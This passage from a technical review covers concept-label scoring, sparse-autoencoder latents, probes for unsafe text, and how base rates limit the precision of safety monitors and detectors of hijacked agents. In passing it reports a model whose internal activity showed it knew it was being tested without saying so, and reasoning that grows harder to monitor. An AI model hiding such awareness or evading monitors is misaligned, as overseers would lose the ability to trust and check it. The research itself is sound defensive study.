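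The subtraction can go too far. A neuron for elephants got the label "elephant tree", a plant, because the comparison images showed other animals in the same surroundings. Halving the strength of the subtraction fixed this. On images of skin lesions, where the two sets of images were almost identical, the full-strength version did worse than an older method, CLIP-Dissect, with every set of candidate labels. Safe conversations that closely resemble unsafe ones might cause the same problem.

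In their main experiments, Bouanani and colleagues tested only the 200 units with the highest average activation in each model. A unit like A, which is active in 25 of a million conversations, would almost certainly not be among them, so the results are weak evidence about the units an auditor of rare harms would most want to label.

Some recent work on language models produces narrower labels. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that an older method linked to "is", "be" and "it" in many kinds of explanatory and narrative text. The new label covers only places where these words define or characterise something. A narrower label is more specific, but checking whether it is more accurate requires counts from ordinary text.

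Evaluation methods do not always reward this kind of precision. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026), a language model compares two descriptions of a neuron using one strongly activating text. The model is instructed not to penalise a description for covering additional themes. This is fair to neurons that respond to several things, but overly broad descriptions also go unpenalised. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) examines how a concept's frequency affects label scores.

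*The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) argues that in transformers, the type of network behind current language models, the most reliable signals of a concept are its very highest activations. This need not contradict the butterfly result. A transformer input consists of many tokens, so one very strong activation may be enough to detect a concept even if most of the relevant tokens activate weakly, whereas AlexNet's butterfly unit had only one chance per image. With sparse autoencoder latents, however, detection worked about equally well whether the researchers used only the strongest activations or a larger share of them.

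## Which scores can tell a good concept label from a bad one when the concept is rare?

A concept label for a neuron, latent or direction can be too broad, such as "animal" for a unit that responds only to dogs, or too narrow, such as "black cat" for a unit that responds to all cats. Researchers usually summarise how well a label fits in a single score. When the concept is rare, several popular scores are almost the same for a correct label and a half-wrong one.

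*Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, by Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), is the most thorough study of this problem. It fits the evaluation methods of 19 earlier studies into one framework. Each method compares two lists, one of how active the unit is on each input and one of whether the concept is present in that input. The second list can come from human raters, a model or an existing dataset.

The paper treats the concept as a prediction of the unit's activity, but the discussion below treats the unit as a detector of the concept, so the terms differ. The paper's "recall" is the share of active inputs that contain the concept, which is called precision below. Its "precision" is the share of inputs with the concept that activate the unit, which is called the hit rate below.

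Neither precision nor hit rate is enough alone. The paper's example is a unit that responds to pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The label "animal" has perfect precision, since every picture that activates the unit shows an animal. The label "dog" has a perfect hit rate, since the unit responds to both dogs. Of the scores in the example, only intersection over union ranks "pet" first, with 1.0 against 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal".

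### Removing half the marks, or doubling them

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng turned this example into two tests. Both start with a label that fits the unit, along with a list of the inputs marked as containing the concept. The missing-labels test deletes half of the marks at random, which imitates a label that is too narrow. The extra-labels test doubles the number of marks by marking additional inputs at random, which imitates a label that is too broad. A useful score should fall in both tests.

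They applied the tests to 18 scores. The main ones, with a, b, c and d as in the table of four counts (a for inputs where the unit is active and the concept present, d for inputs with neither), are:

- *Accuracy* is the share of inputs on which unit and concept agree: (a + d) / (a + b + c + d).
- *Balanced accuracy* averages the share of active inputs that have a mark and the share of inactive inputs that lack one: ½ [a / (a + b) + d / (c + d)].
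- *The area under the ROC curve*, or AUROC, is here the chance that a random active input has a higher concept score than a random inactive one, counting ties as half. The curve itself plots the share of active inputs above a threshold against the share of inactive inputs above it.
- *Mean activation difference* is the unit's average activation on marked inputs minus its average on the rest.
- *F1* is the F-measure from the text-classification studies: 2a / (2a + b + c).
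- *Intersection over union* is the overlap used in Network Dissection: a / (a + b + c).
- *The area under the precision-recall curve* summarises how precision and hit rate trade off as the threshold moves.
- *Correlation* (Pearson's) multiplies each activation's distance from its mean by the concept value's distance from its own mean, averages the products, and divides by both standard deviations.
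- *Cosine similarity* is the same calculation without subtracting the means.

Suppose a unit is active in exactly the 1,000 unsafe conversations of the running example. The label "unsafe" then scores 1 on every measure. The first two columns of numbers in the table show how that score changes. The last two give the paper's results for real units, averaged over eight settings, including image classifiers, language models and a set of probes.

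| Score | Perfect unit, half the marks removed | Perfect unit, marks doubled | Real units whose score fell, half removed | Real units whose score fell, doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.71 | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Cosine similarity | 0.71 | 0.71 | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| Area under precision-recall curve | 0.50 | 0.50 | 95.6% | 99.5% |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| Intersection over union | 0.50 | 0.50 | 93.6% | 99.8% |
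| Area under ROC curve | 0.75 | 0.9995 | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.75 | 0.9995 | 98.7% | 53.7% |
| Mean activation difference | 0.9995 | 0.50 | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| Accuracy | 0.9995 | 0.9990 | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| Precision alone | 0.50 | 1 | 98.7% | 0% |
| Hit rate alone | 1 | 0.50 | 45.7% | 99.8% |

A score passed if, in every test, it fell by more than 0.001 (on a scale from 0 to 1) for more than 90% of units. The scores in the first five rows passed and the others failed.

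Balanced accuracy barely falls when the marks are doubled by adding 1,000 safe conversations to the 1,000 unsafe ones. All 1,000 active conversations are still marked, so the first share stays at 1. Of the 999,000 inactive conversations, 998,000 are still unmarked, so the second share falls only to 0.999. The average is 0.9995, although half of the marks are now wrong. F1 and intersection over union leave out d, the number of inactive, unmarked conversations, so those 998,000 conversations cannot offset the errors.

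The failures depend on how rare the concept is. On bird photographs where every concept appeared in at least 5% of the images, balanced accuracy fell for all of one model's concept units in both tests. For an ImageNet classifier, where each class makes up 0.1% of the images, it fell for only 24% of output units when the marks doubled.

Balanced accuracy does give the right label a higher score, 1 against 0.9995, but so small a difference is hard to measure. Someone who checked 1,000 random inactive conversations in the running example would expect to find only one of the 1,000 wrong marks. With a cut-off of 0.0001 instead of 0.001, balanced accuracy would have counted as falling for nearly all of the ImageNet units, but for an even rarer concept the drop would be too small for that cut-off too.

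Random marks are also a crude imitation of a bad label, so Oikarinen, Yan and Weng repeated the tests on an ImageNet classifier with real categories. They replaced a class with the next broader one, or a broad category with its largest subclass. Balanced accuracy did better than before when the label was too broad, decreasing for 65% of units instead of none, but it still failed. The five scores that had passed the earlier tests also passed these.

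### Turning the question round

Balanced accuracy and the area under the ROC curve depend on which variable is used to predict the other. The versions in the table measure how well the concept predicts the unit. Studies of probes usually measure how well the unit detects the concept, and the scores are then weak on the other test instead. In that direction, doubling the marks for the perfect unit lowers both scores to 0.75, but removing half of them lowers both only to 0.9998. The harmonic mean of the two directions fixes this, and such combined scores passed both tests in the paper's simulations.

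Kopf and colleagues score labels on generated images using the area under the ROC curve in this second direction, together with mean activation difference. They checked the method by comparing true labels with random ones. For one network's output units, the area averaged 0.98 for true labels and 0.47 for random ones. This is an easier test than telling true labels from half-right ones, because a random label is usually completely wrong.

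However, their choice suits their method, which counts the generated images as containing the concept and all ordinary images as lacking it, although some ordinary images may well contain it. Marks are therefore always missing, so it helps to use a score that hardly changes when marks are missing. But such a score cannot reveal that a label is too narrow.

### Units with known functions

In a second experiment, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng used units whose function they already knew, such as the output unit for "zebra" in an image classifier. They scored every pairing of a unit with a candidate label, and again used the area under the precision-recall curve to measure how consistently each score ranked correct pairs above incorrect ones. Guessing gives a value near 0. Averaged over ten settings, correlation reached 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87, the precision-recall area itself 0.84, F1 and intersection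 over union 0.81, and the ROC area 0.77.

These averages mix easy and hard tasks. With the 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes and their true labels, almost every score ranked the pairs nearly perfectly, and even precision alone reached 0.999. Adding 400 broader categories lowered precision alone to 0.08 and mean activation difference to 0.19, while correlation stayed at 0.94. A weak score can therefore look excellent if the candidates don't include labels that are nearly right.

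Cosine similarity came second, but the paper advises caution about it. Adding 1 to every activation of the concept units in the bird model cut cosine similarity's result from 0.90 to 0.04 in the paper's table (the text gives a larger drop) and left all the other scores unchanged. The next layer can cancel such a constant, so it need not affect the network's output. Correlation avoids the problem by subtracting the means.

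### Top-and-random sampling

Most of these scores require knowing, for each input, whether the concept is present. To save work, researchers often use top-and-random sampling, in which half of the test examples are the inputs that activate the unit most strongly and the other half are chosen at random.

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) made this approach well known. GPT-4 wrote a label for each neuron in GPT-2 XL, then used only the label to predict how active the neuron would be on each token of some test excerpts. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations. OpenAI released labels for all 307,200 neurons and reported that over 1,000 labels scored at least 0.8, which it took to mean that each of these labels accounts for most of its neuron's strongest activity.

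Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, examined 300 of those high-scoring labels. They had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing phrases that fit each label, and checked whether the neuron responded to those phrases. They also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron, and checked whether that text fit the label. The neurons responded to 64% of the phrases (the hit rate), and only 50% of the text that activated them fit the label (the precision). One neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another.

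The average F1 was 0.56. Among these 300 labels, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the original score, so a higher score did not indicate a better label. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as active, which probably gives lower precision than a stricter threshold would. Even so, the hit rate shows that many labels were too broad.

They attribute this to the original score's small sample of ten excerpts per neuron, five with top activations and five random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The top excerpts all contain "2000", so they fit the label. Only a random excerpt containing "2001" could expose the mistake. If one excerpt in a thousand contains it, the chance of finding one among five is about 0.5%, so the faulty label will almost certainly get a perfect score.

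Larger samples help less than one might hope. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng simulated a perfect unit using 25 top-activating and 25 random inputs, then doubled the number of inputs marked as having the concept. The correlation fell in 93% of trials for a concept present in 10% of inputs, 23% for one present in 1%, and 2.7% for one present in 0.1%. These rates are close to the chance that 25 random inputs include a wrongly marked one.

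Methods with similar weaknesses are still in use. In 2024, EleutherAI, a research group, introduced "detection", in which a language model reads a label and picks out the texts that should activate a latent, and "fuzzing", in which the model judges whether the right tokens are highlighted. Both use balanced accuracy. EleutherAI warned that random counterexamples provide little evidence against labels that are too broad, and that this matters more as latents become sparser. It suggested drawing counterexamples from similar latents instead. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models, still listed the fuzzing score in 2026.

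### Sampling and rating rare concepts

Oversampling strong activations is harmless if the analyst corrects for it by weighting each example by its probability under random sampling divided by its actual probability of selection. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) use this correction in *Beyond Top Activations*. Their method uses an image-and-text model that needs little compute to estimate which images are likely to contain the concept, and samples more often the images expected to affect the correlation most. One-fifth of the draws remain random, so every image has a chance of selection.

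People then judge whether the concept is present, and their mistakes cause another base-rate problem. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, notes that for rare concepts, even a low error rate produces more false positives than true positives. The 2026 study put the error rate of its online raters at about 23%. If that rate applied to all 50,000 images in the dataset, and 50 of them contained the concept, one rater would correctly mark about 39 images and wrongly mark about 11,500.

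A majority vote does not solve this, because it ignores how rare the concept is. *Beyond Top Activations* instead uses Bayes' rule with a prior probability that the concept is present. With a prior of 5%, one of the study's settings, and a rater error rate of 23%, two "yes" votes out of three raise the probability to only 15%, yet a majority vote would record the concept as present. Three "yes" votes raise the probability to 66%. The calculation assumes that raters err independently, which is doubtful for images that confuse everyone.

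Better sampling and better use of the ratings cut the cost about fortyfold, to $2.16 per neuron-label pair. The researchers could then test five labelling methods on 200 neurons in two image classifiers. Even the best method's labels had an average correlation of only about 0.2 with the neurons' activity. Methods based on large language models did no better than simpler ones, partly because they described only the strongest activations and produced labels that were too specific.

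### Passing scores still depend on prevalence

A correlation of 0.2 is hard to judge without knowing how common the concept is. The table shows scores for the label "unsafe" on three features of the running example.

| Feature | Correlation, traffic | Correlation, balanced sample |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.61 |
| C | 0.03 | 0.44 |

By correlation, A fits the label slightly better than B in traffic, but B fits it six times better in the balanced sample. F1 always ranks labels in the same order as intersection over union, so it also puts C ahead of B there. Balanced accuracy in the detector's direction does not depend on class proportions, so it is 0.785 for B in both datasets. This makes it convenient for comparing datasets, but it is also insensitive to missing marks.

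An average F1 over many units also depends on how rare the concepts are. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tests sparse autoencoders on artificial data with 16,384 known features, so it needs no human raters. It matches each latent to the most similar feature and reports the average F1. The features' base probabilities of being active range from 40% down to 0.05%. A latent with a hit rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% would have an F1 of 0.94 for a feature at the top of that range and 0.08 for one at the bottom. A low average can therefore result from poor latents or from many rare features.

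Oikarinen, Yan and Weng describe their tests as necessary but not sufficient. Cosine similarity passed both tests, but its performance still collapsed when the activations shifted. The evidence is also weaker for hidden units than for output units, because nobody knows the correct label of a hidden unit. The researchers instead used the label with the highest intersection over union, which may favour that score.

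Huang and colleagues also tested what the neurons do in the network by replacing a neuron's activation with its value from another input and checking whether the model's answer changed accordingly. They found little or no evidence that the neurons played the role their labels suggested.

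## Do features inside language models pick out unsafe text reliably?

The scores in the previous section test the label of one latent at a time. Auditors often start instead with a collection of unsafe text and want to know which of a model's many thousands of latents distinguish it from safe text.

Most studies use a similar method. Researchers collect unsafe and safe examples, often in equal numbers, and run them through a language model with a sparse autoencoder attached. The autoencoder gives every latent a value at every token, so the researchers reduce each text to one value per latent, usually the highest in the text or the one at the last token. They rank the latents by how much they differ between the two groups, have a language model label the top ones, and then read examples to check the labels.

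*Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025) compares two models instead of two sets of text. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on bad medical advice, which made it misbehave on other subjects too. They ran the original and the retrained model on the same prompts and selected the 200 latents, out of 131,072, that best matched the change in average activity. Claude labelled these latents and rated their relevance to misalignment from 0 to 10. Switching off ten that the researchers judged relevant significantly reduced the rate of misaligned answers, so the ranking had identified latents that affected the model's behaviour. But the same ten latents had also risen in a version of the model trained on good data, by more than the researchers expected. Without this comparison, an auditor would have attributed the whole rise to the bad advice.

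### Three ways to rank latents

The simplest ranking rule is the difference in frequency, which is the hit rate minus the false-positive rate. Normalised PMI, the scaled logarithm of lift, is another option. Many studies use the difference in mean activation, which also takes into account how strongly a latent activates:

**difference in mean activation = hit rate × average strength in unsafe texts − false-positive rate × average strength in safe texts**

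Average strength here covers only the texts in which the latent is active. For the last column of the table, we assume average strengths of 5 for A, 2 for B and 4 for C in both safe and unsafe conversations.

| Feature | Difference in frequency | Normalised PMI, traffic | Normalised PMI, balanced sample | Difference in mean activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 1.14 |
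| C | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 1.60 |

In traffic, each rule ranks a different feature first. The difference in frequency ranks B first. Like information gain, it ranks rare but distinct kinds of harm low, because a latent active in only 2% of unsafe texts can score at most 0.02.

Normalised PMI ranks A first in traffic but last in the balanced sample. In that sample, lift cannot exceed 2, so A and B both have a PMI of about 1 bit, and their order depends on the normalisation. This divides A's PMI by 6.6 bits, because A occurs together with "unsafe" in only 1% of the sample, and B's by 1.7 bits.

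The difference in mean activation puts C first only because C activates twice as strongly as B. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, use this rule but warn that latents may not be on the same scale, so the rule can favour a strong latent that discriminates poorly. In earlier work they cite, correcting for scale helped probes that used fewer than 32 latents but made little difference to probes that used more. Lists meant for people to read are usually short, so auditors should probably correct for scale. Strength can also be useful information, since a latent that is active in nearly every text may still activate much more strongly in unsafe ones.

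Many researchers rank features by the size of the difference and ignore its sign. Feature D, which marks safe conversations, then ranks first by frequency, with a difference of 0.60.

### Comparing whole datasets

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, compare datasets by the difference in how often concepts occur, and use normalised PMI to find concepts that occur together. Their autoencoder has 65,536 latents and takes the activations of Llama 3.3 70B as input. Llama can process text from any source, so the same method can compare the outputs of many other models.

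They tested the dataset comparison on film descriptions with known genres and answers written in known tones. GPT-5 scored how well the top five latents matched the true difference, giving 1 for the same, 0.5 for related and 0 for unrelated. The scores averaged 0.75 for films and 0.8 for tones. They then compared Grok-4's answers with those of nine other models on 1,000 prompts. A language model turned the labels of the top 200 latents into at most ten hypotheses, and another model checked every answer for each hypothesised property. By that count, Grok-4 clarified ambiguities 20 percentage points more often. The final figures therefore don't depend on the latents or their labels, which were used only to choose what to count.

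To test their method on rare patterns, Jiang and colleagues planted ten texts among 990 ordinary ones. The planted texts combined properties that seldom go together, such as Croatian with many emojis or the rules of baseball with slang. Comparing frequencies would work poorly here, because the frequency of a property found only in the planted texts can differ by at most 0.01 from that in a corpus without them. They instead looked for pairs of latents with high normalised pointwise mutual information (PMI) and dissimilar labels, and recovered the planted combinations. A language model asked to find correlations in the same texts gave inconsistent results when the order of the texts changed.

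Such a search can also find pairs that occur together by chance. The autoencoder has about 2.1 billion pairs of latents. If each latent were active in just one text, chosen at random from 1,000, about 2.1 million pairs would share a text by chance, and each would get a perfect score of 1. Requiring dissimilar labels would not remove them. The pairs therefore need an independent check, which Jiang and colleagues made on 5,000 internet comments and 5,000 other texts. A language model judged where each concept occurred, and they recalculated normalised PMI from its judgements. The pairs found with latents generally scored higher than those proposed by a language model or a topic model. In the comments, latents for offensive language occurred together with latents for race, gender and religion, much like the identity terms that Dixon and colleagues found in their toxicity data.

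Only 61,521 of the latents in the autoencoder, which the company Goodfire supplied, have descriptions. Jiang and colleagues suggest this may be because Goodfire removed many harmful features. The 6% without descriptions could include the latents that matter most to an auditor searching for unsafe text.

### Do latents make better detectors than ordinary probes?

If latents correspond to the concepts a model uses, a detector built from a few of them should work well, perhaps better than a probe trained on the raw activity. An early test at Anthropic gave this idea some support. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues (2024) used synthetic examples to train detectors for harmful prompts about bioweapons. On prompts that were translated into other languages or encoded, the latent-based detector had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the one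 using raw activity. With a larger autoencoder on Claude 3 Sonnet, however, the raw-activity detector did slightly better on a dataset labelled "human". They presented the work as preliminary.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a much broader test on 113 classification datasets. For each dataset, they picked the method with the best AUROC on validation data, first from five ordinary kinds of probe and then from the same five plus probes on latents. They then compared the two choices on test data. With balanced classes and plenty of examples, they picked latent probes for 14 of the 113 datasets, but adding these probes to the options slightly lowered average test performance.

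They also varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, in 19 steps, keeping the same share in training and test data. Adding latents brought no meaningful average improvement at any step. This is good evidence that adding latents does not help on average when classes are moderately imbalanced, but 5% is 50 times the base rate in the running example. The smallest test sets had about 100 cases, so at 5% they would have only about five positives. AUROC also does not account for the base rate, so it cannot show how many false alarms a detector would raise in traffic.

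Kantamneni and colleagues suspect that some of the earlier success came from comparisons with weak baselines. On 60 of their datasets, probes using each latent's maximum activation over the whole text beat ordinary last-token probes 19.6% of the time. When they added ordinary probes that could also use the whole text, that figure fell to 8.7%.

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* that classifiers using latents reached F-measures above 0.8 on tasks such as detecting jailbreaks and toxic comments, and beat both word statistics and probes on raw activity. The same objection applies to the comparison with probes, because the latents came from every token while the probes read only the last token.

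In a research update from Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect harmful intent. They used 4,046 prompts for training and 3,850 from different sources for testing, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. Some test prompts looked harmful but were not, because an added instruction asked for something innocuous, such as putting the text in capitals. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect even on the new prompts. The best single latent did worse. Probes that combined five or more latents closed most of the gap, but they lost more accuracy than the ordinary probe on the new prompts, contrary to what the team had expected.

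Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that this does not test whether autoencoders find a model's real concepts, because even a perfect set of latents might not give detectors that generalise better. A member of the DeepMind team replied that if ordinary probes can detect harmful intent and latents can't, this still counts against latents as a practical tool. Both points seem right. For an auditor, the result means that an ordinary probe is more likely than latents to detect unsafe text well, though latents may still help show what the probe has learned.

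### Harm, topic or style?

A collection of unsafe examples differs from a collection of safe ones in many ways besides safety. When Smith and colleagues inspected their top-ranked latents, they found that one of the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts was a latent for question marks. The harmful prompts were all instructions, while the harmless set included questions.

That latent closely resembles D, which is present in many safe cases and no unsafe ones. Converting the results to the base rate of live traffic would not help, because that assumes the hit rate is right. People with harmful aims do ask questions, so a hit rate of zero reflects this collection of cases rather than harmful requests in general.

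Bricken and colleagues found a similar latent in their bioweapons data. It was active on instructions about academic formatting, such as word counts and italics, and their detector used it as strong evidence that a prompt was harmless. In three of the synthetic datasets, it was active in 10–15% of examples, mostly harmless ones. Removing the latent and retraining the detector worsened performance on most of the synthetic test sets but made no difference on the "human" one. The synthetic test sets had the same flaw as the training data, so using formatting as evidence improved the detector's scores on them.

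Topic is harder to separate from harm than punctuation is. Suppose every unsafe example in a collection asks about making poisons, and the safe examples are ordinary chat. A latent for chemistry might be active in 90% of the unsafe examples and 2% of the safe ones, a likelihood ratio of 45. If the safe examples were chemistry homework instead, the same latent might be active in 85% of them, and the ratio would fall to about 1.1.

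Labelling can then hide the mistake. Jiang and colleagues follow a procedure in which a language model labels a latent after seeing ten phrases that activate it and ten random phrases that don't. If the activating phrases come from the unsafe collection, they all involve harmful chemistry, so the label "requests for dangerous chemicals" fits them. The random phrases can't reveal the mistake, because they exclude anything that activates the latent, including harmless chemistry.

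Labels can also be wrong in less predictable ways. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, although its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another latent separated ChatGPT text from human text with an AUROC of 0.82, but it mostly responded to full stops, and the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end with one. The researchers also found this flaw with an ordinary probe by running it on 2.8 million tokens of other text and looking at where it was most active, so latents are a convenient way to find such problems but not the only one.

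Pairing the examples removes some of these differences. For *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) built 10,000 pairs of queries about pornography, politics, violence and terror. For each query containing one of these concepts, a language model wrote a version that left the concept out and changed as little else as possible. The researchers kept latents that passed thresholds for precision and hit rate on these pairs, and produced explanations for 1,758 safety-related latents in a small Qwen model.

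The query pairs in *Safe-SAIL* control for style well, but a latent that passes this test may still detect terrorism as a topic rather than support for it. A history student's question about a bombing has the same topic. Testing whether a latent separates harmful from harmless uses requires safe and unsafe queries on the same topic, as in the 70 pairs of *The Entanglement Wall*. Precision in *Safe-SAIL* is also measured on a set where half the queries contain the concept. A latent with 90% precision on these pairs has a likelihood ratio of 9, so its precision would be less than 1% if only 0.1% of queries contained the concept.

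Testing on data from new sources is another safeguard. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) tests probes for malicious prompts only on benchmarks that contributed nothing to their training, so the probes are less likely to score well by relying on quirks of the training data. The probes detected malicious prompts better when the model was first asked to classify the input. Even a request with no meaningful criterion helped them rank malicious prompts above harmless ones, while naming the real criterion improved precision at low false-positive rates. The benchmarks contain only single-turn chats, so the results may not carry over to long conversations or to agents using tools.

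### Why long texts cause false alarms

Taking a latent's maximum over a text gives every token a chance to set it off. Suppose B's false-positive rate of 3% applies to conversations of 1,000 tokens. If activations were independent, a safe conversation of 10,000 tokens would be like ten short ones, and the chance of at least one activation would be

**1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 26%**

Even if B's hit rate rose to 100% in the longer conversations, its likelihood ratio would fall from 20 to less than 4. Real activations tend to cluster, so the false-positive rate probably rises less than this calculation implies, but it still rises.

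Differences in length can also create associations that have nothing to do with safety. If the unsafe examples are ten times as long as the safe ones, perhaps because jailbreaks need long prompts, a latent that activates at random could appear in 26% of the unsafe examples and 3% of the safe ones. The resulting likelihood ratio of about 9 would look like evidence of danger. Bricken and colleagues report that taking each latent's maximum activation over a prompt gives their classifier about 100 times as many active latents as reading only the last token. They suggest that this may have let it overfit the synthetic data.

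Adding up activations does not solve the problem. Gallifant and colleagues count a latent as present if its activations over the text add up to more than 1, so a long text can pass the threshold through many weak activations. Averaging can miss a short harmful passage in a long document, because the passage hardly changes the average.

This is why Kramár and colleagues chose maximums for Gemini's probes despite the arithmetic above. They found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, and that a common design, which averages over tokens with learned weights, raised too many false alarms on long prompts. One of their replacements takes the highest-scoring token for each part of the probe. Another averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average, so one stray token has less influence. However, they set the thresholds on short prompts and used long ones only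 for testing.

An auditor can avoid much of the problem by setting the threshold on whole conversations of realistic length. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* does this for records of AI agents at work, because a single false flag can interrupt a harmless session. Its test set has 6,282 records, averaging about 19 scored chunks each. If errors were independent, a probe would have to wrongly flag no more than about 0.3% of chunks to keep false alarms to 5% of harmless 19-chunk records.

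### When there are only a few unsafe examples

Researchers who balance their data usually throw away most of the safe text, which they need to judge rare latents. In a balanced sample of 2,000 conversations, latent A would appear in about 20 unsafe ones and almost certainly no safe ones. A latent with the same hit rate but a false-positive rate of 0.1% would have a 37% chance of also appearing in no safe ones. In that case, the two would look identical in the sample, even though A's precision in traffic is 80% and the other latent's is 2%.

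Probes can also benefit from the extra safe text. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers with one to ten positive examples. They compared balanced training with training on all available negatives, 1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty. For the five best probes, the extra negatives raised AUROC by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains almost disappeared.

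The results are encouraging for detecting dangerous behaviours that have been seen only a few times, but spam is a much easier concept than most unsafe behaviour. When the probes moved from emails to text messages, the extra negatives slightly lowered the hit rate at a false-positive rate of 1%. Doubling the number of positives with examples written by GPT-4o-mini raised AUROC by 0.026, but increasing it tenfold or twentyfold made the probes worse. Tyagi and Heimersheim suspect that the probes began to learn the style of the generated text, which would be the same kind of confounding as with the question marks.

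Some researchers try to avoid using labelled unsafe examples. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) starts by sorting safe text into clusters according to its latents. This avoids the quirks of a particular collection of unsafe text, but if a detector flags whatever fits no cluster, most of what it flags could easily be harmless text that is just unusual.

### From latents to written descriptions

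Newer tools describe a model's internal activity in sentences instead of scoring a fixed set of latents. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two copies of a language model together. One turns the activity at a given point into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activity from that description. The training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not explicitly require the descriptions to be true or even readable.

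Anthropic used the method in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model's internal activity indicated that it was being tested, although its output did not mention this. The researchers confirmed the case studies with independent methods. In a benchmark where AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with access to the descriptions did better than agents without them.

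These results show that written descriptions can produce good leads, but not how often a description of ordinary traffic would mention deception or testing when neither is present. Anyone using a monitor that searches the descriptions for such words has to measure both its hit rate and its false-positive rate.

Monitoring internal activity matters more as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey concludes that improving, evaluating and deploying monitors of internal activity has become more urgent.

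## How many flagged cases are really unsafe, and do reviewers judge this correctly?

Once a monitor is running, someone has to deal with the cases it flags. The share of those cases that are really unsafe is the monitor's precision. With π for the base rate, h for the hit rate and f for the false-positive rate,

**precision = πh ÷ [πh + (1 − π)f]**

This is the odds rule from the first section, expressed in proportions instead of odds. Feature B has a hit rate of 60% and a false-positive rate of 3%. The table shows how its precision changes if both rates stay the same.

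| Base rate | Precision of B | False alarms per unsafe case flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 0.05 |
| 10% | 69% | 0.45 |
| 1% | 17% | 5 |
| 0.1% | 2.0% | 50 |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 500 |

When a class is rare, lowering the false-positive rate improves precision much more than raising the hit rate does. At a base rate of 0.1%, B would have a precision of only 3.2% even if it caught every unsafe conversation. Cutting its false-positive rate to 0.3% instead would raise precision to 17%. For half of the flagged conversations to be unsafe, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.06%, the hit rate times the base rate.

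In *HALLMARK* (2026), Kim, Brendel and Reizinger came to a similar conclusion about tools that look for invented or inaccurate references in scientific papers. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 91% of the bad references and wrongly flagged 15% of the good ones. Its precision was 87% in their test, where 54% of references were bad, but would be below 6% if only 1% were bad. Letting GPT-5.1 look references up in databases raised its hit rate from 84% to 97% and its false-positive rate from 41% to 48%. At a base rate of 1%, its precision would be 2% with or without the lookups.

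### Detectors for hijacked agents

An AI agent is hijacked when someone other than its user gets it to act on their behalf. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) examines eleven evaluations of detectors that look for signs of hijacking in records of agents' actions. Attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of each evaluation's test cases, and no evaluation varied that share.

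They then tested several detectors on AgentDrift, a set of synthetic records. One detector, a logistic regression based on the tools an agent used and summary features such as the number of steps, had an AUROC of 0.879. At a threshold chosen to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data, it caught 77% of those in the test data and wrongly flagged 19% of the test sessions without attacks. About half of the test sessions were attacks, so roughly 80% of its alerts were correct.

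If 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision would be 7.6%. A team checking 1,000 sessions would get about 203 alerts, of which 15 would be real attacks. At a base rate of 0.1%, precision would be 0.4%. A neural network that also uses the order of the steps had a precision of 24% at the 2% base rate, about three times the 7.6% above, although its AUROC of 0.936 doesn't look like a huge improvement.

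A third detector, which reads the full text of each record, raised no false alarms on the 825 test sessions without a successful attack. Its measured precision is therefore 100% at any base rate. But with only 825 sessions, the true false-positive rate could still be about 0.4%, so Abbasi and colleagues give a lower bound on precision of 77% at a base rate of 2%. At a base rate of 0.1%, that lower bound falls to about 15%. Showing that precision is at least 50% at that base rate would take 4,000 to 5,000 safe sessions without a false alarm.

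### The mix of safe cases

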